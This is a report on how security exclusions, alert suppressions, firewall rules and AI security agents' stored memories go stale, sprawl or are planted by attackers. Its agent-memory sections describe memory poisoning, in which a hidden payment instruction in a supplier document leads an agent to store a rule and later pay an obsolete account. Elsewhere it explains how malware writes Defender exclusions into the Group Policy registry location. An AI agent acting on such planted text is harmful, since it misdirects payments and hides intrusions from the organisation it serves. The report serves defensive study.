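# Expiry, Revalidation and Sprawl of Security Exclusions, Suppressions and Agent Memories

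## Exclusions, suppressions and agent memories, and what can go wrong with them

Security software watches computers, networks and cloud accounts for signs of attack, and the people who run it keep lists of what it should ignore. For example, they may set an antivirus product to skip certain folders, or a cloud monitoring service to archive certain warnings without notifying anyone. Security agents, which are language-model systems that investigate or close security warnings, now also keep their own notes about activity that earlier looked harmless. In this report, an "entry" is any stored exception or remembered fact that makes a security tool or agent ignore, allow or close something. Entries often stay in force after the reason for them has gone, and attackers sometimes add their own.

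### Alerts, false positives and the need for exceptions

An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some activity has matched a rule or a model of suspicious behaviour. Alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for evidence of compromise. Analysts there triage the alerts, working through them and gathering context from logs and other tools. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an account of an agent at work in such a centre, describes how analysts must decide whether an alert is a genuine intrusion or a benign event that happens to match a detection rule. Most alerts are benign. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, put the daily load at tens of thousands of alerts, with confirmed compromises a negligible fraction. For their experiments, they replayed four days of recorded logs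 through a monitoring system and sampled 1,247 alerts. Of these, 1,022 were benign, and 433 came from a single rule that fires on every successful login to a mail server.

People loosely call all such alerts false positives. *False Positive*, a glossary page from the US standards agency NIST, includes among its definitions the case where a tool "incorrectly classifies benign content as malicious". Microsoft's guidance for a product that watches user accounts uses the term more narrowly, for an alarm about something that never happened. It calls real activity without malice, such as the known behaviour of an approved application, a "benign true positive". An exception that silences alarms about things that never happened loses very little, but one that silences alerts about real, expected activity can also hide an attacker doing the same thing. For that reason, Microsoft advises analysts to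 classify benign true positives separately.

Every detection tool needs exceptions, because it usually lacks the information that makes an activity legitimate. For example, a rule can detect that a program opened ten thousand files, but it has no access to the contract under which the company bought the program. Narrowing the rule to exclude that program's behavior would also let some attacks through. Administrators also add exclusions for reasons unrelated to alerts. Microsoft lists slow machines and applications that malfunction when scanned, but it warns that an exclusion "creates a protection gap" and asks administrators to find the root cause before adding one.

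### Four kinds of entry, tried on one backup program

In an invented example, a program called backup.exe runs every night on a file server, FS-02. It opens thousands of files within minutes and sends compressed copies to another machine. This looks roughly like data theft, so a detection rule fires each time.

An exclusion is an administrator's instruction to an antivirus product not to inspect something. In Microsoft Defender, a single command can add one. According to *Add-MpPreference*, Microsoft's reference page for the command, an exclusion for the process backup.exe exempts the files that backup.exe opens, but the program itself is still subject to scanning. The nightly backup would copy any malware among those files unscanned, and no alert would be recorded. On Linux, according to Microsoft, an antivirus exclusion still allows a separate monitoring component to raise alerts about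 the same file, whereas a "global" exclusion removes detections, alerts and visibility.

A suppression switches off notification. The rule still fires on backup.exe, but the software hides or closes the alert. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service for its cloud, still generates matching findings (alerts), but archives them immediately and keeps them for 90 days, according to AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty*. An administrator can therefore check weeks later what a suppressed program has been doing. GuardDuty also offers something close to an exclusion, a list of trusted internet addresses. It generates no findings for those addresses except ones drawn from domain-name lookups, according to AWS's *Managing Amazon GuardDuty findings*. AWS's *Why didn't GuardDuty generate any finding types after I activated GuardDuty* recommends the suppression rule over the trusted list, because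 staff can then review what the service detected.

A broad suppression in GuardDuty weakens detection as well as reducing alerts, because findings also go to other software. A finding archived this way does not start a malware scan, and GuardDuty does not use it when linking separate events into a multi-stage attack.

With an allowlist, a tool blocks or reports everything by default, and each entry exempts one item. In a learned allowlist, software writes the entries from past behaviour or decisions. SUSE's *Modes* describes a product that protects containers, which are applications packaged to run in isolation. In "Discover" mode, the product observes processes and network connections and creates rules that permit them. SUSE considers several hours of this enough for most applications and a few days enough for some. After that, according to NeuVector's *Process Profile Rules*, which documents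 the same technology, the product reports or blocks any unfamiliar process, or a familiar one run by a different user, depending on the mode.

A comparable tool on FS-02 would add backup.exe to its allowlist when it ran on the first night. That allowlist would only control whether the program may run. A separate rule about mass file reading would still fire, so a learned allowlist may be the wrong tool for the original complaint. It would also permit an intruder's program that ran during the learning period. NeuVector partly guards against this with a built-in check for some well-known suspicious processes.

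Agent memory is text or records that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. Here the rule fires, the alert reaches the agent, and the agent retrieves a note that backup.exe is the nightly backup. Because of the note, the agent skips the searches that it would otherwise run before closing the alert. Microsoft sells an agent with a memory feature, the Security Alert Triage Agent. When an analyst overrules the agent and explains why, the software rewrites the explanation as a "lesson", which the analyst can preview and save to the agent's memory. The agent later uses the lesson as supporting evidence on similar alerts, but the lesson alone doesn't determine the verdict. Microsoft currently limits this feature to email and collaboration alerts, so the backup note would need an agent with a more general memory. The note's scope is also less precise than a file path's, because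 whether it covers a program of the same name on server FS-03 depends on how the model interprets the sentence.

In practice, these effects overlap. According to Microsoft, after an analyst saves a suppression rule in Defender, the next screen offers to add the file to an allow list, so a decision to stop alerts about a file can become a decision never to block it. Suppression can also leave an agent with fewer alerts to work from. Microsoft's agent, for example, does not triage alerts that a suppression rule has already resolved.

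### What an entry records

Whoever finds an entry later has to decide whether to keep it using only the information recorded in it. Eight fields would cover most of what they need. The values below are illustrative.

| Field | Value for the backup program | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | backup.exe on FS-02 | Does tonight's alert fall under the entry? |
| Effect | Close alerts as benign | Which protection comes back if the entry goes? |
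| Reason | It is the nightly backup | Does the reason still hold? |
| Author | The agent, after an exchange with a named analyst | Who can confirm the entry, and had they the authority to make it? |
| Supporting evidence | Alert number, job schedule, fingerprint of the program file | Was the entry right when made, and is this still the same program? |
| Creation date | 3 March | Does the entry date from the weeks of a known break-in? |
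| Last-used date | Last night | Would anyone notice if it went? |
| Expiry date | 1 June | When does it end if nobody acts? |

Real entries record much less. The Defender command has parameters for a path, a file extension, a process and an internet address, but none for a reason, an author or an expiry date. Defender's suppression rules add a name and a free-text comment. Careful administrators use free-text fields to record more, as in AWS's *Security team example*, where the sample rule's description includes its date, author and reason. A colleague can understand that description, but software cannot reliably use it to sort rules or retire them on time. Microsoft's triage agent keeps better records than any of these. Its feedback page lists the user, the submission date, the original words, the resulting lesson, the alert number and a status, but not a date of last use or an expiry date.

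An agent can cause harm by dropping an expiry date when it stores information. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. An attacker hides a payment instruction, valid only through June 30, in a supplier's onboarding document. The agent stores the payment details as a supplier preference without the date. On July 13 it retrieves the preference, which now looks like a standing rule, and sends an invoice payment to an obsolete account.

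### Wrong, stale and planted entries

Some entries are wrong from the start because the analyst or agent misread the activity. For example, backup.exe might already have been an intruder's tool when the note about it was written. Agents are likely to make such errors. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent's investigation, and every one missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. An agent that turned its closed alerts into memories would store such mistakes as facts.

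A stale entry was right when someone made it, but the reason for it or the thing it refers to has since changed. For example, if the company switches to another backup product in May and nobody deletes the note, the agent keeps closing alerts about any program on FS-02 that has the old product's name. AWS's *Deleting suppression rules in GuardDuty* says one reason to delete a rule is that it no longer depicts expected behaviour. But someone has to know about both the change and the rule to do this, and the engineer who retires a backup product may never have heard of the rule.

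A planted entry is one that an attacker wrote or caused to be written. Malware with administrator rights can add an antivirus exclusion for itself, and a sentence in a document can lead an agent to store a false memory, an attack known as memory poisoning. Complete fields don't prove that an entry is legitimate, because an attacker with access to the list can supply a plausible reason and an employee's name. The planted entry may look tidier than most legitimate ones.

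The categories can overlap, but they call for different questions. For example, the payment instruction in the supplier's document was planted, and it did its damage after it had gone stale. A sufficiently careful check when an entry is written could in principle catch one that is wrong or planted, but not one that goes stale later, because there is nothing to find yet.

### Why a bad entry is hard to notice

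A bad entry hides the evidence that it is bad, however it became so. Further alerts would normally reveal a misjudgement about backup.exe, but the entry keeps them from reaching anybody. Suppose that an exclusion stops all inspection of the program. The probability of a month without alerts is then 1 whether the entry is right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the entry is wrong are multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is 1, so they stay the same. Someone who put the chance of error at one in 50 on the first day should still put it at one in 50 after a year without alerts.

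The other kinds of entry leave more evidence, but somebody has to look at it. An archived GuardDuty finding might show a program connecting to a new address, if an analyst opens it within the 90 days. An agent's record of closures is poorer evidence because it gives the verdict "benign" every night whether or not the activity is harmless, and people can easily mistake a long run of identical verdicts for confirmation. Defender shows analysts how colleagues resolved similar alerts, which saves time but could also pass an initial mistake on to people who never saw the original alert.

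Empty search results are especially likely to mislead agents. When the searches in Tsegai and colleagues' experiments returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Those searches came back empty because of what the agents chose to look for, not because of an exclusion. But an exclusion could produce the same empty result, and an agent would have no ready way to tell whether the activity hadn't happened or just hadn't been monitored. One bad entry could therefore help to produce others. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described a related concern: as they delegate more to language models, they worry less about false positives and more about attacks missed through over-reliance. Missed attacks are harder for an analyst to notice than false positives because they don't appear in the queue.

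### A running example with numbers

Adding illustrative numbers to the backup note makes it possible to compare different policies on the same case. A security agent stores the entry "the program backup.exe on server FS-02 is the nightly backup; close its alerts as benign". The entry has a scope, an effect and a reason, but lacks the other five fields. The agent writes 10 entries a week, and one in 50 is wrong or planted.

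If a list gains ten entries a week and one in 50 is bad when written, it gains one bad entry every five weeks on average. If nothing ever leaves the list, it holds 520 entries after a year, about 10 of them bad, and 1,040 after two years, about 21 of them bad. The bad share stays at 2%, but the number of openings grows. If every entry instead lasted exactly *L* weeks, the list would level off at 10*L* entries, 0.2*L* of them bad. These figures exclude entries that go stale later, because they count only those that were bad when written. An average also understates the danger from planted entries, because the attacker chooses what they cover.

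The rate of one in 50 is an assumption, and published results fall on both sides of it. Each of the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared missed at least 91 of 225 attack alerts and dismissed at most about 1,140 alerts, so at least 8% of its dismissals were attacks. Their own improved design, in which a second agent challenges each proposed verdict, missed about 7 attacks in roughly 1,020 dismissals, or 0.7%. Attacks made up 18% of that sample but are far rarer among live alerts, which would lower the real rate. Attempts to plant something in an agent's memory, which the sample did not include, would raise it.

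## Why lists of exceptions grow: the record of firewall rules

A list of exceptions sprawls when people or software add entries faster than anyone removes them. Researchers have studied this longest in firewalls, which check network traffic against an ordered list of rules and accept or block each connection. A firewall normally blocks any connection that no rule accepts, so each accept rule is an exception, much like an antivirus exclusion. An old rule can leave open a path that nobody needs any more.

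### Inflow, outflow and Little's law

The entries in force at any moment are a stock, like the water in a bath. New entries flow in, removed entries flow out, and the level rises for as long as the inflow is larger. If both flows stay steady for long enough, the level settles at a value given by Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues:

entries in force = arrival rate × mean lifetime

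If ten entries are added to the list each week and stay 13 weeks on average, the time that each week's entries spend on the list adds up to 130 weeks, so on average 130 entries are in force at once. Individual lifetimes can vary, because only their mean affects this result.

In the running example, nothing is ever removed, so the mean lifetime of an entry has no limit and the list keeps growing. After two years it has 1,040 entries, about 21 of them bad.

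A list can keep growing even when most of its entries are removed. Suppose a team adds ten entries a week, removes nine of them after four weeks, and never removes the tenth. The short-lived entries level off at 36, but after two years there are also 104 permanent ones, which make up about three-quarters of the list.

The law also applies to the bad entries separately. If they last as long as the others, they remain 2% of the list. But an attacker has an incentive to make a planted entry look too important to delete. If good entries last 13 weeks on average and bad ones last a year, the list settles at about 138 entries, of which about 10 are bad. Bad entries then make up 7.5% of the list, although they are only 2% of new entries.

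### Why people keep entries that they don't need

Suppose an administrator finds a firewall rule that accepts connections to a server she doesn't recognise. If she deletes the rule and an application still needs it, the application stops working and the change log shows her name. Keeping a rule that nobody needs has no visible effect. An intruder might use the opening years later, but investigators would probably blame a stolen password or an unpatched server first, and she may have changed jobs by then.

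Some invented numbers show how this can lead a careful administrator to make the wrong choice for her employer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rule is still needed, in which case deleting it would cause an outage costing $5,000. If the rule is not needed, it has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling a break-in that costs $1 million. Deleting the rule costs the company $50 on average and saves it about $99 in the first year alone, so deletion is better for the company. But if the administrator takes all the blame for an outage and only a tenth of the blame for a break-in, her share of the expected loss is $50 if she deletes the rule and about $10 if she keeps it, so she keeps it.

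This argument is strongest for firewalls. If an analyst deletes an alert suppression that is still needed, the usual result is an extra alert, which is annoying but easy to fix. For suppressions and agent memories, the larger obstacle may be that nobody has a reason to look at them.

Research on intrusion-detection rules supports this second explanation. These rules do the opposite of exceptions, since they raise alerts when traffic matches a description of malicious activity. For *Ruling the Rules* (2022), Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán studied a company that monitors hundreds of client networks and interviewed seven of its analysts and rule developers. Staff revised rules either when they had no other work or when a rule raised too many alerts. The researchers concluded from the deletion records that there "seems to be little reason to throw out rules".

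The pattern extends beyond one company. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals from nine organisations. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it triggered, and 16 mentioned false positives, but only three mentioned missed attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) likewise used alerts and incident reports to separate good rules from noisy ones at a commercial operations centre, a method that reveals little about a rule that has never fired. An exception will nearly always pass such a test because its purpose is to reduce alerts, so if staff review only what disturbs them, they will review exceptions last.

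Waiting also makes the decision harder. *Provably Secure Networks* (Diekmann, 2017), a doctoral thesis on firewall analysis, describes rule sets about ten years old that still run on core firewalls although their administrators no longer understand them. The rule sets used iptables, the standard Linux firewall, which has more than 200 features for matching traffic. Diekmann built a tool that translates such a rule set into a simple overview of which addresses may reach which others. The tool doesn't try to work out what the company wanted the rules to permit because, as Diekmann explains, that would mean guessing the author's intent. If nobody recorded why a rule was added, even a perfect analysis of its effect can't recover the reason.

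### Errors in corporate firewalls

Avishai Wool, an engineer at Tel Aviv University, published the first quantitative survey of corporate firewall configurations in 2004. He examined 37 rule sets, collected from Check Point firewalls in 2001, for 12 kinds of error. More complex rule sets tended to contain more errors. Firewalls running later versions of the software had slightly fewer errors.

A larger follow-up, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2018), analysed 84 rule sets collected between 2003 and 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's PIX firewalls. Wool looked for 36 kinds of error that could occur on either product. As an outsider he didn't know what each company meant to allow, so he counted violations of accepted practice. For example, he counted an error if web traffic from outside could reach more than 256 internal addresses, since very few networks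 have that many web servers. He counted each kind of error at most once per firewall, however many rules caused it.

Many of the firewalls were poorly configured. On 42% of them, outsiders could reach Microsoft file-sharing services, which worms often attacked at the time. More than 60% had a rule that let a group of machines connect to any destination using any service. More than 80% let over 256 addresses send email directly to the outside, although Wool acknowledges that this may be appropriate for a small company without its own mail server.

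To compare the two products, Wool needed a measure of complexity that worked for both. For Check Point he multiplied the number of rules by the number of interfaces (the firewall's network connections) and added the number of named machines and groups that the rules refer to. A Cisco configuration repeats its rules for each interface, so there he took the number of lines in the file and subtracted 50 for standard text. He then fitted a line to the data:

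number of error types ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

The formula predicts about six kinds of error for a firewall with a complexity of 100, about 14 for one with 1,000, and about 22 for one with 10,000. Each doubling of complexity adds between two and three. The median Check Point firewall had a complexity of 1,117, and the median number of errors was 14, close to the prediction. Cisco firewalls had about five fewer errors than Check Point firewalls of similar complexity, but this advantage disappeared among the largest firewalls, of which there were only five.

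Wool concludes that complex rule sets are apparently too much for administrators to manage. That may be right, but the correlation would appear even if administrators managed large rule sets as carefully as small ones, because a firewall with 600 rules has more chances than one with 60 to contain at least one rule of each bad kind. In the running example too, the number of bad entries keeps growing while their share stays at 2%.

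The two explanations lead to different advice. Wool recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. If mistakes happen because people lose track of long lists, this should reduce them. If mistakes simply increase in proportion to the number of rules, it mainly spreads them over more machines, although each mistake then exposes a smaller network. Removing unneeded rules would help under either explanation.

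In the follow-up, firewalls running later software versions no longer had fewer errors. Wool's explanation is that eight of the 12 errors in the first survey depended on general settings, whose defaults Check Point had improved. The 36 errors in the second survey all depended on rules that administrators wrote themselves, which a vendor can't easily correct.

These figures describe firewalls from more than 20 years ago, at organisations that had chosen to buy auditing software. Wool notes that some bought it because they found their rules unmanageable, so the sample may be worse than average. He found that large rule sets contain more kinds of mistake, but he measured complexity and errors at one moment and did not measure the age of rules, so his data don't show how long any mistake had been there.

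### Shadowed rules, dead rules and hit counts

Administrators who want to delete rules safely often start with dead rules, which no longer match any traffic. Some of these can be identified from the rule list alone. Most firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so a later rule has no effect if earlier rules match all the traffic it covers. Cuppens, Cuppens-Boulahia and García-Alfaro (2019), in *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components*, call such a rule shadowed.

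In one of their examples, the first rule accepts source addresses 10 to 50, the second accepts 40 to 90, and the third blocks 30 to 80. The third rule never applies, because the first two have already accepted every address it would block. Software that compares rules only in pairs would miss this, since neither accept rule covers the whole blocked range alone. Deleting the third rule would not change what the firewall does, but someone wrote that rule to keep those addresses out, and the firewall is letting them all in. The administrator should therefore find out which rule is the mistake before deleting anything.

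Cuppens and colleagues call a rule redundant if it applies to some traffic but the firewall would make the same decisions without it. Suppose the first rule blocks addresses 10 to 50, the second accepts 40 to 70, and the third accepts 50 to 80. The second rule handles addresses 51 to 70, which the third would accept anyway, so the second is redundant however much traffic it matches.

A shadowed rule can also take effect again. For example, an old rule might accept outside connections to FS-02, the file server in the running example, while a newer rule above it blocks them. If someone deletes the newer rule during a cleanup, the old one starts accepting those connections again, even though nobody decided to allow them. It is safer to delete the shadowed rule first.

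Other rules are dead because the traffic they served has ended, but nobody can tell that from the list alone. Many firewalls keep a hit count, the number of times traffic has matched each rule. A count of zero is weak evidence that a rule is unneeded, because it covers only the period since the counter last started. A rule for a job that runs one day a year has about a 75% chance of showing no hits in a random 90-day period. A rule for switching to an emergency site may show none for years.

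The danger depends on how many rules serve rare jobs. Suppose half of all rules are unneeded and match nothing, 5% serve a yearly job, and the rest match traffic every week. After 90 days, about 54% of the rules have a count of zero, and about one in 14 of those is still needed. An administrator who deleted 1,000 of these zero-count rules would break about 70 yearly jobs. Counting for a full year would protect the rules for yearly jobs in this example, but not the emergency rules.

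A high hit count is also weak evidence that a rule is needed, because it includes every matching connection, whether from an employee or an intruder. If the company retires backup.exe and another program takes its name, the old entry still gets hits.

### How long entries last in comparable lists

Researchers have measured how long entries last in some other lists that people maintain in a similar way. In *Who Filters the Filters*, Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018) traced nine years of changes to EasyList, the most popular list of rules for blocking advertisements in web browsers. They also visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days to see which rules matched anything.

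Static analysers check program code for likely faults without running it. Programmers can silence a warning by adding a comment to the code, and these comments are a closer parallel to security suppressions. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined such comments in ten open-source Python projects and followed 2,146 of them through the projects' histories.

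| List | Growth | Share with no observed effect | Main harm from an outdated entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement-blocking rules (Snyder and colleagues) | 124,615 added and 52,146 removed in nine years | 90.16% of network and exception rules, over 74 days | Slower browsing |
| Code-warning suppressions (Hu and colleagues) | Generally upward across ten projects | 50.8%, in the newest version of the code | A later fault goes unreported |
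| Intrusion-detection rules (Vermeer and colleagues) | The provider's own set rose from 20 to 2,065 between 2008 and 2021 | 85% of about 130,000 rules, including commercial ones | False alerts |

Half of the rules that EasyList's maintainers removed had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. Typical lifetimes are probably longer, because that figure excludes rules still on the list and any lifetime longer than the nine years studied. The maintainers added almost 14,000 rules a year on average. By Little's law, the list would stay at the size it had reached at that rate only if the average rule lasted a little over five years.

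Programmers often remove suppressions of code warnings sooner. More than 800 of the suppressions Hu and colleagues followed lasted less than 309 days, and programmers who removed one usually did so within months. The others tended to stay, and one project still had suppressions in August 2023 that dated from April 2015, although its programmers worked on the code throughout. If security exceptions follow the same pattern, an entry that survives its first year is likely to last many more, and permanent entries will come to dominate the list, as in the calculation above.

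Removals also tend to come in bursts. In one of the projects, suppressions dropped from 530 to 230 when programmers deleted 199 files, along with the suppression comments in them. Another project went from 290 to 105 when it switched analysers. Vermeer and colleagues found occasional purges too, and many of the rules deleted from one vendor's sets referred to attackers' servers and certificates that were out of date. Even so, an analyst in *Alert Alchemy* reported easily finding addresses and other traces of attacks that were three or four years old in a paid rule set.

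A suppression written inside a file is deleted with the file, but an agent's note about backup.exe is stored separately, so it remains after the company removes the program. Linking each entry to the thing it describes could help keep a list short, because the system could then delete the entry when that thing is removed, or at least notify someone.

Suppressions don't always start with a false alarm. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) found that false positives were behind only a minor share of suppressed code warnings, and that a significant number of suppressions added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that create work later. Hu and colleagues found that false positives were a common reason, along with misleading messages and badly configured tools. The proportions differ between the two studies, but both suggest that better detection alone wouldn't stop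 new suppressions.

Old entries can still be useful. In EasyList the most heavily used rules were old, so deleting rules purely by age would have removed some of the most useful. One rule from September 2010 matched 748,330 times during the 74-day test. Rules already on the list when the test began averaged about six matches a day if they matched at all, compared with 0.65 for newer ones.

### Unused entries and risk

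How much the share of unused entries reveals depends on how the researchers observed use. Hu and colleagues had the strongest method, because a static analyser reads all the code and can list every warning that a comment is hiding. If it lists none, removing the comment today changes nothing. Snyder and colleagues could observe only the pages that their software visited, from one American region and without logging in. Vermeer and colleagues had alerts only up to mid-2018 but rules up to 2021, so some of the rules with no alerts may be newer than the last recorded alert. Companies that sell firewall-cleaning software also advertise percentages of unused rules, but these mean little unless the company states how long it watched and which customers it counted.

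Even an accurate share of unused entries does not measure risk. A high share of unused detection rules is little cause for concern. Vermeer and colleagues found that 0.5% of rules produced more than 80% of alerts, which helps explain how a set can grow to tens of thousands of rules without overwhelming analysts. An unused exception is more dangerous because it stays available to anyone who finds it. A firewall rule for a dismantled server exposes nothing until someone assigns the server's address to a new machine, which the rule then exposes. An entry planted by an attacker may also show no use until the attack.

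Hu and colleagues checked 1,537 histories of code suppressions and found only 59 suppressions that later came to hide additional warnings. Those warnings numbered at least 184, and the programmers may never have meant to silence them. Six of the 59 had been hiding nothing before, which shows that an entry with no effect can start to hide warnings later. In the wider sample, the most common kind of suppression, at about 35%, concerned conventions such as naming and style. Only 0.5% of the Python suppressions concerned security vulnerabilities.

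The largest risks may come from rules in constant use. More than 60% of the firewalls in Wool's larger sample let some machines use any service to reach any destination, and such a rule could easily have a high hit count. An administrator could delete every unused rule on one of those firewalls and still leave its most permissive rule in place. A high share of unused rules still shows that removal has fallen behind and, if usage was observed well, that much of the list could be deleted with little disruption.

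Rarely used rules can also be moved to a slower check instead of being deleted. Snyder and colleagues propose that a browser check only the commonly used blocking rules before it loads an item, and check the rest in the background. If a background rule matches, the browser adds it to the rules it checks before loading. In their tests, this was 62.5% faster than the standard method and kept over 99% of the blocking, but an item that only a rare rule covers gets through once.

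The same idea would carry even less risk for alert suppressions. A tool could disable any suppression unused for some months, and if the activity returned, an analyst would receive one alert and could restore the entry. Disabling a firewall rule that was still needed would instead cause a failed connection, possibly during the emergency the rule was written for.

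## Antivirus exclusions that are out of date or added by malware

Antivirus exclusions can outlast their purpose, as firewall rules do. Malware can often add its own exclusions to Microsoft Defender, the antivirus product that comes with Windows.

### The four kinds of Defender exclusion

Defender scans files on a schedule, on demand, and in real time as programs open them. Administrators can exclude items from these scans in four ways. The table follows Microsoft's current guidance and, for internet addresses, *You Can Run, but You Can’t Hide*, the security company Huntress's account of how attackers misuse exclusions. The examples on the file server FS-02 are invented.

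| Exclusion | What Defender skips | When | Example on FS-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | One file, or everything under a folder | All scans | The folder where backups wait for copying |
| File extension | Every file with that ending, in any folder | All scans | Files ending in .bak |
| Process | Files that a named program opens | Real-time protection only | Files that backup.exe opens |
| Internet address | Inspection of network traffic from that address | As traffic arrives | The machine that stores the copies |

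According to Huntress, the most useful exclusions for attackers are path and extension exclusions, which exempt files from every kind of scan. Extension exclusions are especially broad because they apply in every folder. If Defender skips .bak files, an intruder can give a malicious file that extension and store it anywhere on the disk.

A process exclusion covers fewer scans, but Microsoft warns that it also stops Defender from inspecting the program's network traffic and from enforcing rules against behaviour typical of attacks. Microsoft's newer guidance limits process exclusions to real-time protection, whereas its reference page for the command that adds exclusions lists them as applying to scheduled scans as well.

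On Windows, as on Linux, an excluded file can still be flagged in other ways. According to Microsoft's *Configure and validate exclusions based on file extension and folder location*, exclusions don't apply to every part of Defender for Endpoint, the company's paid monitoring service for business computers.

### Who can write an exclusion, and why it stays

An administrator can add an exclusion on a single computer through the Windows Security app or PowerShell, the Windows command language. Larger organisations send exclusions to many computers with central tools such as Group Policy, Configuration Manager or Intune. Windows stores the local and central entries in separate parts of the registry, its settings database, and Defender uses both.

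By default, according to Microsoft, Defender merges exclusions that a local administrator adds with those from central management tools. Malware with administrator rights can therefore add its own folder to a list that the security team believes it controls. Microsoft's order of precedence ranks the central tools above PowerShell, but it doesn't prevent this because it applies to conflicting settings, and an extra folder doesn't conflict with the existing list.

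Malware can also make an exclusion look like central policy. Huntress found that Defender blocks direct changes to the part of the registry where it stores local exclusions. An attacker with administrator rights can still write an exclusion to the part that Group Policy uses, and the exclusion takes effect after a restart. Someone who later checked only the registry would find it in the place meant for the company's own policies.

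Like the PowerShell command, Microsoft's instructions for Intune don't include a field for an end date, although Microsoft does set expiry dates on some allow entries for email. An Intune policy has a description field, but a review date written there wouldn't remove the exclusion. Microsoft tells security teams to review exclusions periodically and record why each one exists. It also advises against adding exclusions for problems that might occur later, since nobody can check whether a problem that never happened has gone away.

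Defender's "troubleshooting mode" does undo some changes automatically. It lets an administrator temporarily change security settings that tamper protection has locked. When the mode ends, according to Microsoft, Windows returns the protected settings to their previous state. An administrator could use this mode to add an exclusion and test whether Defender is slowing down an application, without having to remember to delete the exclusion afterward.

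### Exchange Server: the original fault went away

An exclusion can become out of date because someone fixes the fault behind it, something else starts using the excluded location, or attackers learn to exploit it. Exchange Server, Microsoft's email software for organisations that run their own servers, is a well-documented example of the first case.

An antivirus program can destroy data by locking or quarantining a database file while Exchange is writing to it. For years, Microsoft therefore told administrators to exclude many Exchange folders, processes and file types from scanning. In *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (2023), its Exchange team advised them to remove four of these exclusions: the folder of temporary files for web pages, the folder of components for IIS (the Windows web server that Exchange relies on), the PowerShell process, and the process that runs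 web applications in IIS.

These four exclusions covered places where an intruder would be likely to leave malicious code. Attackers who break into a web server often install a web shell, a page that runs whatever commands they send it. They may also install a malicious module, which the server loads as if it were one of its own components. The Exchange team warned that the old exclusions could prevent Defender from detecting web shells and malicious modules, which it called the most common security issues.

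The team had tested the removal on Exchange 2019 with the latest updates and Defender, and found no effect on performance or stability. For Exchange 2016 and 2013, it said only that it believed removal was safe. It told administrators who had problems to restore the exclusions and report the issue. The tests are good evidence that Exchange 2019 with Defender no longer needed the exclusions, but weaker evidence for servers with other antivirus software. Microsoft didn't say when the exclusions had stopped being necessary, so some servers may have carried the risk for years without any benefit.

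The threat persists. *Beyond the Patch*, by Haag, a researcher at the security company Splunk, describes attackers who broke into SharePoint, another Microsoft server product that runs on IIS, in July 2025. They installed malicious modules that survived both security patches and restarts. Antivirus software on an Exchange server that still had the old exclusions would have had difficulty detecting the same technique.

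After Microsoft changed its advice, administrators still had to remove the four entries from existing servers themselves. Microsoft's current list, *Running Windows antivirus software on Exchange servers*, omits them but still has more than 20 folders, more than 40 processes and 12 file extensions. Microsoft recommends excluding the extensions, which include .txt, .log and .config, as a fallback in case a folder exclusion fails or someone moves the files. This also exempts every text file on the server from scanning.

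Even the current list can produce stale entries, because four of its folders belong to a voicemail feature that Exchange 2019 doesn't have. An administrator who copied the whole list from a 2016 server to a 2019 one would exclude folders that Exchange never uses. Defender provides a partial safeguard, since Microsoft says that a quick scan checks the Exchange folders regardless of exclusions. But a quick scan only finds files that are present when it runs, so it can't stop a malicious file as it arrives, as real-time protection can.

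### Re-registered domains: something else moved in

An antivirus exclusion, like a firewall rule for a dismantled server, can end up covering something new. If a company uninstalls a backup product but keeps the exclusion for its folder, Defender will skip whatever anyone puts there later.

Researchers have measured a similar problem with internet domain names, which security teams often put on allowlists. A company rents a domain for a year or more at a time. If it stops paying, someone else can register the name, and computers that trusted the old owner will keep trusting the new one. In *Domain-Z*, Lever, Walls and colleagues use the term "residual trust" for the reputation that passes to a new owner along with the name.

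The owner gets several chances to prevent this. For common endings such as .com, the registrar must try to notify the owner twice before the domain expires and once afterwards. It usually deletes the domain from the public directory within 45 days of expiry. The old owner then has 30 days to recover it. If they don't, anyone may register it five days later. This can take up to about 80 days in total.

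The deletion is also meant as a warning, because it stops websites and email from working. Benedictine University got no such warning. It used another organisation's servers as a backup for directing its internet traffic, and when that organisation's domain expired, the university's other servers kept working, so there was no outage. An advertising company then bought the domain and sent some of the university's traffic, potentially including email, to its own site. There is even less warning with an excluded folder, because Defender doesn't report anything when the program that used the folder is uninstalled.

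In another case, an unofficial software site for Debian Linux moved to a new address, and someone unknown to the Debian community registered the old one. Many computers still listed the old address as an update source, so Debian's maintainers had to ask users to remove it by hand.

Lever and colleagues compared about 179 million domains that expired between late 2008 and mid-2015 with 320,009 domains on public lists of malicious sites and about 6.1 million domains that malware had contacted in tests. They found 27,758 domains that appeared on a public list only after expiring, or 8.7% of all the listed domains. They also found 238,279 domains that malware contacted only after they had expired. Listings after expiry rose from 784 between 2009 and 2012 to over 9,000 in 2014 alone.

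Malware also contacts harmless sites, so the researchers treat contact with a domain as an indicator of abuse, not proof. The two groups together total 263,847 domains, or about one in 680 of those that expired. The rate is probably higher for domains on a company's allowlist, because an attacker can choose which expired names to buy and would prefer trusted ones.

Lever and colleagues also say that harmless domains often stay on allowlists after a change of owner. Their evidence is that only 1.4% of the domains that malware contacted after the domains expired ever appeared on a public blocklist. This evidence is weak, because a domain can be missing from a blocklist without being on an allowlist, and some of these domains may have been harmless.

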